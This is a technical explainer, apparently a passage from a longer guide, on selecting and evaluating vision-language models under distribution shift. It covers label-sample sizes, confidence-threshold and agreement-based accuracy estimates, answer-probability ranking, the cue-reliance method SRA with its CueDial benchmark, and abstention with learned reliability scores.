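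Even with a fixed list of conditions, a model's worst score may come from a condition in which nobody could do well. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of patient groups, found it hard to define a sensible worst case because the best achievable score differs between groups. If people can read only 50% of the signs in dense fog, a model's score of 45% in fog may be less of a concern than its 70% at dusk, when people can read 98%. The company can report the human score for each condition, or it can report each model's regret, which is the best candidate's score in that condition minus the model's own.

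Some rare conditions, such as a person lying on the tracks at the railway crossing, have to stay on the list because of the harm they could cause. They would barely affect an average over the worst tenth of use, so they need a separate requirement. If the company allows at most one miss in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 independent trials without a miss to show at 95% confidence that the miss rate is within that limit. Nobody can stage that many at a real crossing, so most would have to be simulated, and the result would be only as reliable as the simulator's match to the real site.

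## Choosing a model when the target has few labels or none

Choosing the better of two models usually takes far fewer labels than showing that a model misses at most one case in 1,000, which takes thousands of trials. An engineer with 10,000 unlabelled pictures from the target can label a small random sample and run every candidate on it. If even that is too much work, the engineer can use one of several methods meant to rank the candidates without target labels, or with labels shared across many targets.

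### How many labels a choice takes

An item that both models get right, or both get wrong, does not help to decide between them. Let q be the share of items that only one of the two models gets right, and δ the better model's true lead in accuracy. The better model has about a 95% chance of scoring higher on a random sample if

number of labels = 2.7 × (q − δ²) / δ²

For an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, 7.8 replaces 2.7. With q = 20%, the formula gives these numbers:

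| True lead | Labels for a 95% chance that the better model scores higher | Labels for an 80% chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 50 | 150 |
| 5 points | 210 | 620 |
| 2 points | 1,350 | 3,900 |

Halving the accuracy gap between two models roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which is better, but a wrong choice also loses less accuracy when the gap is small. If two models differ by 2 points, choosing by coin toss has an expected regret (the chosen model's shortfall from the best candidate) of 1 point, so using 1,350 labels to choose would raise expected accuracy by at most 1 point.

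A small labelled sample can work well even with many candidate models. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026), an October preprint, tested 21 open generative VLMs on yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. In four fifths of the questions, the scene suggested an object that was absent. Mohammad and Younis picked the model with the fewest errors on a labelled sample of the test questions, then measured that model's regret on the rest. On photographs from the OpenImages collection, average regret was 5.1 points with 24 labels, 2.7 with 100 and 1.9 with 200. On photographs from the Objects365 collection, it was 4.0, 1.6 and 1.1. A random choice would have given an average regret of about 10 points on OpenImages and 8 to 9 on Objects365, so 100 labels removed roughly three quarters of the regret.

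### Thresholded confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates a model's accuracy on the target from its confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer. The evaluator runs the model on labelled familiar items and finds the confidence threshold above which the share of answers equals the model's accuracy on those items. The estimated target accuracy is then the share of unlabelled target items for which the model's confidence is above that threshold.

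Suppose a model gets seven of ten familiar items right:

| | Confidence in each of ten answers | Above 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar items | 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62, 0.55, 0.41 | 7 |
| Target items | 0.97, 0.92, 0.88, 0.79, 0.73, 0.66, 0.58, 0.52, 0.47, 0.39 | 5 |

Any threshold between 0.62 and 0.74 leaves seven familiar answers above it. At 0.70, five target answers are above the threshold, so the estimated target accuracy is 50%. Average confidence on the target would give an estimate of 69%, which is probably too high, since the model's average confidence on the familiar items was 77.5% and its accuracy only 70%.

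Garg and colleagues tested the method on ordinary image classifiers. Its accuracy estimates for natural shifts of ImageNet were off by 0.8 points on average when confidence was measured by how concentrated all the class probabilities were. Using average confidence as the estimate gave an average error of 6.0 points. The method's estimates were much worse when the target contained types of object missing from training, such as new kinds of ape in the class "ape". The average errors on two such datasets were 11 and 18 points.

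The method assumes that the threshold found on familiar items also gives the right count on the target, which unlabelled data cannot confirm. Suppose a model calls a parcel damaged whenever it sees a dark mark. In the familiar data, half the parcels are damaged, and marks appear on 90% of damaged parcels and 30% of intact ones, so the model is 80% accurate. In a new warehouse, 84% of parcels have marks. If this is because 90% of parcels there are damaged, the model's accuracy is 88%. If marks are simply more common, and a parcel with or without a mark is damaged as often as before, its accuracy is 77%. The unlabelled pictures would look the same in both cases. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift without assumptions about the shift or the model.

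When a model is confidently wrong, its mistakes fall above the confidence threshold. Mohammad and Younis overlaid photographs with a sentence denying that a visible object was there. The models misled by the sentence still had a mean confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.94 on clean photographs.

Confidence can also rise without any change in accuracy. Test-time adaptation adjusts a CLIP-type model using unlabelled target images. In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried several such methods on ImageNet-A. One of them, TPT, left the model's answer unchanged on 83% of the images but raised average confidence on those images by 12.9 points. An engineer who kept the old threshold would wrongly conclude that the model had become more accurate on them. Jiang and colleagues correct for this by flattening each adapted prediction until it is no more concentrated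 than the zero-shot prediction, without changing the chosen answer.

### Agreement between models

Another estimate uses two copies of a model, trained on the same data with different random settings. The evaluator runs both on the unlabelled target and takes the share of items on which they disagree as the estimated error rate. For questions with two possible answers and two copies with the same error rate,

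disagreement = 2 × (error rate − share of items that both get wrong)

The estimate is therefore correct if the copies share half of their mistakes. If each copy has an error rate of 20% and both are wrong on 10% of items, they disagree on 20%, which matches the error rate. If both are wrong on 18%, they disagree on only 4%, and the evaluator would estimate their accuracy at 96% instead of 80%.

In tests by Garg and colleagues, this method's estimates were off by 6.2 points on natural shifts of ImageNet and 17.9 points on product reviews, compared with 0.8 and 1.6 for thresholded confidence. People who download a finished VLM also rarely have a second copy trained with other random settings, but they can compare different candidate models with one another. *Agreement-on-the-line* (Baek and colleagues, 2022) uses agreement between neural networks to predict performance under distribution shift,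 and Mohammad and Younis include a selector based on it in their comparison.

Different models can share mistakes too. *Target-Checked Reliability Score Refinement for Video Question Answering* (Ren and Chandra, 2026) tested three video-language models from different developers on 178 two-option questions about videos that contradict common expectations. All three models gave the same answer to 65% of the questions, and 85% of these shared answers were wrong. On questions where the evidence was clearly visible and nothing unexpected happened, 31% of shared answers were wrong. The models had probably learned the same expectations about everyday events, so their agreement reflected those expectations more than the video.

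### Ranking by answer probabilities

An engineer who only wants to rank models does not need an estimate of their accuracy. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Ranked from Within*, rank generative VLMs by how certain they are of their answers on the unlabelled target. A VLM writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a probability. One of the best scores in the study uses the least likely token in each answer:

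uncertainty of an answer = −ln(probability of its least likely token)

If a model writes "North America" with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.95, its uncertainty on that answer is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. The evaluator averages this uncertainty over all the questions and ranks the model with the lowest average first. Averaging over the tokens in each answer works less well for multiple-choice questions. In "B. Columbia", the letter largely determines the words after it, so averaging would make the model look more certain than one that writes only "B".

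Across 32 models, the rank correlation between this answer-probability score and accuracy averaged 0.76 over nine benchmarks. The correlation ranged from 0.49 on the exam questions of MMMU to 0.94 on ChartQA, which tests chart reading. Ranking the models by their accuracy on another benchmark gave a mean correlation of 0.60. But Tu and colleagues used only one other benchmark at a time, so the result does not show that answer probabilities rank models better than average accuracy over several benchmarks would.

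The method was less consistent on 15 variants of a single model, LLaVA. The correlation was 0.97 for reading text in photographs, where the variants' accuracies differed by more than 20 points, and 0.29 for AI2D's questions about diagrams, where they differed by only 4.

Tu and colleagues also ranked models by their accuracy on 50 labelled target items:

| Target | 50 labelled items | Answer probabilities, no labels |
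|---|---|---|
| AI2D (diagrams) | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| MMMU (exam questions) | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 0.98 | 0.93 |

They consider the probabilities more stable, mainly because of the MMMU result. But the labels did better on two of the four targets, and labelling 50 items usually takes less than a day.

When a developer does not release probabilities, the evaluator can randomly sample several answers to each question and measure how similar they are. Versions of this method had mean correlations between 0.64 and 0.73.

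Ranking models by probability assumes that a given probability means about the same accuracy in every model. Suppose model A is right 80% of the time with a typical probability of 0.85, and model B is right 70% of the time with a typical probability of 0.95. The method would wrongly rank B first. Tu and colleagues warn that developers could exploit this by training models to be overconfident.

### Scoring models by the cues that mislead them

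Shift-Reliance Alignment (SRA), the method that Mohammad and Younis propose, doesn't use the candidates' confidence on the target and doesn't even run them there. It starts from cues, which are features such as the surrounding scene or text in the image that can suggest a wrong answer. Each model gets the score

predicted error = source error + sum over cues of (reliance on the cue × share of target questions on which it misleads)

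Source error is the model's error on labelled familiar questions, and reliance is the extra error it makes when the cue misleads. The user picks the model with the lowest score.

Suppose a single cue misleads on a share d of the target questions. Model A's predicted error is 0.10 + 0.40d and model B's is 0.16 + 0.10d. These are equal at d = 0.2, so A is better below that share and B is better above it. If the cue never misleads, A's error is 10% and B's is 16%. At d = 0.5, A's error is 30% and B's is 21%, so choosing A for its lower source error would give a regret of 9 points.

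To measure reliance on the scene, the researchers took 100 labelled photographs from COCO and erased an object while leaving the things that usually appear with it. They might, for example, erase a computer mouse from a desk but leave the keyboard and screen. They then asked the model whether the erased object was there and, as a control, whether an unrelated absent object, such as a giraffe, was in the same edited picture. Subtracting the control error removes mistakes caused by traces of the editing or by a model answering "yes" to everything. To measure reliance on text, they pasted a sentence denying that a visible object was there, and used a sentence confirming it as the control. Measuring a new model takes about five minutes.

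The share d has to come from the unlabelled target pictures. For pasted text, the researchers used software that reads text in images. For scenes, a CLIP model or an object detector flags questions about objects that seem to be missing. Such detectors make many mistakes, so their error rates have to be measured on labelled items from the same collection: 650 for OpenImages and Objects365, and 1,200 for COCO. On COCO, the corrected share is

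d = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The COCO detector flagged 37.7% of the misleading questions and 21.3% of the others. The estimated share of misleading questions is calculated by dividing by the difference between these rates, 0.164, so each additional percentage point of flagged questions raises the estimate by about 6 points. On six new test sets in which 80% of the questions were misleading, the estimates ranged from 59% to 100%.

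### How well the choices turned out

No single ranking of models could have answered all these questions. Across 18 models, error on questions about random objects had a rank correlation of −0.15 with hallucination on questions about objects the scene suggests. Reliance predicted some failures well. When measured with pasted words, it had a rank correlation of 0.93 with how badly handwritten stickers on real objects misled nine models that were not used to design the score. Six of the nine share an architecture, so this result is weaker evidence than it would be from nine unrelated models.

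Mohammad and Younis then fixed their predictions in advance and tested the selections on new pictures where 80% of the questions were misleading. On OpenImages and Objects365 together, the model with the lowest source error had an error rate of 30.4%, compared with 18.8% for SRA's choice. They had also predicted an improvement on COCO, but the error rates there were 6.6% and 6.4%, which is no clear difference. COCO's misleading questions were easy. All 21 candidates answered about 70% of them correctly in the earlier test sets, compared with 31% on OpenImages. SRA's predicted average error on the new COCO pictures was about 35%, while the actual average was below 8%, so its scores can help rank models but are poor forecasts of accuracy.

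The large improvement also came from replacing one model with another. On all eight test sets from OpenImages and Objects365, source error selected InternVL3-14B and SRA selected Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the earlier, broader comparison, the two methods selected different models on 29 of 87 test sets, and SRA's choice was better on 27 of those. SRA still did better on 26 when Qwen2.5-VL-7B was removed from the candidates, so the method does not depend on that one model.

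The table gives mean regret in points for test sets in the broader comparison. The best fixed model, Qwen3-VL-4B, had the lowest regret overall, which nobody could have known beforehand. The "fewest false yes answers" rule always uses the model that made the fewest such errors on POPE, a standard hallucination test.

| Test sets | Lowest source error | Best fixed model | Fewest false yes answers | SRA |
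|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random objects | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Edited images | 10.9 | 16.5 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| Objects the scene suggests, half of them absent | 5.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Mostly misleading, COCO | 2.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Mostly misleading, OpenImages | 13.6 | 12.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mostly misleading, Objects365 | 12.5 | 7.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

SRA's pick was never far from the best model, whereas every other rule's pick was more than 10 points below the best on at least one kind of test set. SRA had its largest advantage on the edited images, which resemble the ones used to measure reliance. On OpenImages and Objects365, the simple POPE rule picked the same model as SRA without needing a detector.

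For a single target, labelling may still be the better option. Labelling 650 items from the target and picking the model with the fewest errors on them gave the same regret as SRA on OpenImages (1.8 points) and slightly higher regret on Objects365 (1.3 against 0.9). On COCO, doing this with 1,200 labels gave a regret of 2.4, against 3.3 for SRA. The detector's labels are worthwhile when one set can be used for many targets from the same collection, or when running every candidate on every target takes a lot of compute.

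### CueDial

To compare selection methods as a cue becomes more common, Mohammad and Younis built CueDial, a benchmark in which the share of misleading questions rises from 0 to 50%. For each share, they averaged a method's regret over 30 test sets. The table shows the highest of these averages, in points, with ranges over two to four image collections and 30 candidate models:

| Method | Pasted text denies the object | Sticker names another object | Scene suggests an absent object |
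|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | 40.6–43.5 | 3.4–5.2 | 3.2–6.6 |
| Average confidence | 31.5–43.4 | 4.0–7.6 | 2.1–9.4 |
| Agreement between models | 17.2–32.5 | 12.4–18.3 | 2.3–9.1 |
| Nuclear norm | 5.3–6.9 | 2.3–3.0 | 2.1–9.4 |
| Lowest source error | 16.7–25.9 | 4.6–6.9 | 2.2–9.6 |
| SRA | 1.3–2.7 | 4.6–6.9 | 3.7–6.3 |

Methods based on confidence failed badly when pasted text said a visible object was absent, because the misled models stayed confident. The nuclear norm, a score that rises when a model's answers are both confident and varied, did much better. A model that follows the pasted text answers "no" to almost everything, which probably lowers its score. On misleading scenes, thresholded confidence did better than SRA on three of the four collections, even though SRA was given the true share of misleading questions there rather than an estimate.

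The confidence-based results also depend on which models are being compared. When ten more candidates were added, choosing by average confidence gave a regret of about 40 points on the stickers as well. One weak but overconfident model can rank first, so an engineer should drop candidates that do badly on familiar questions before ranking the rest by confidence.

SRA has so far been tested mainly on yes/no questions about whether an object is present. It also requires someone to name the right cue, because the score leaves out any misleading cue in the target that nobody has listed. Reliance on sentences that deny an object had a rank correlation of −0.50 with the damage done by stickers, even though both cues are text in an image.

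Adding up the accuracy drops from separate cues only approximates the drop from all of them together. In a trial on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on misleading backgrounds, the sum differed from the combined drop by 14 points on average. The combined drop was usually smaller, because the sum counts an error twice when either of two cues alone would make the model misclassify the same image.

### Letting the model abstain

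If no candidate model is accurate enough on the target, the system can answer only when it is confident and pass the other cases to a person. This requires a reliability score that ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Ren and Chandra measure the ranking by sorting the answers from most to least reliable, calculating the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averaging these rates. If a model gets three of four questions right, its accuracy is 75% regardless of the ranking, but this average is 0.06 when the wrong answer comes last and 0.52 when it comes first.

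They trained classifiers to produce a better reliability score than the model's own confidence. The classifiers use how the answer probabilities change when the model sees other frames of the video, and whether two other models agree. An early version, trained on five datasets, lowered the average error measure by 11% on one new video benchmark and 20% on another. On a third, Video-MME-v2, the improvement was only 0.09%, and the ranking became 1.2% worse for one of the three models. They had tried to detect such failures by checking whether the unlabelled videos resembled the training data, but the check missed this failure. The loss was small, but in one of the earlier tests, a learned score used without any check had made the ranking 16% worse.

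Ren and Chandra label half of the target videos and rank answers by a learned score only if it reliably improves the ranking on those videos. Otherwise, they rank answers by the model's own confidence. Among the half of answers ranked most reliable, this reduced the error rate from 37% to 31% on HERBench, a benchmark of long videos, and from 15% to 8% on the shorter videos of the Perception Test. An error rate of 31% is still too high for most uses, even if a person handles the other half of the questions.

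The check needed about 1,000 labelled questions on each benchmark. With smaller samples, it sometimes accepted a score that made the ranking worse. When a fifth of the Perception Test videos were labelled, this happened in one trial out of 60, and the ranking became 16% worse. The same 1,000 labels could also be used to choose the model. If the questions were independent and q were 20%, the labels would give a 95% chance of identifying the better of two models about 2.3 points apart. HERBench's labelled questions come from only 34 videos, so they would be less reliable for telling two models apart.

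Letting a model abstain can change which model is the better choice. On the HERBench test questions, Qwen3-VL was slightly more accurate than InternVL3.5, at 47.6% to 46.4%. But InternVL3.5's own confidence ranked its answers better, with an average error measure of 0.33 against Qwen3-VL's 0.37 (lower is better). With the learned scores, Qwen3-VL was slightly better, at 0.28 to 0.29. An engineer who plans to let the system abstain should therefore compare the candidates on the answers they would keep, using the reliability score the system will use.
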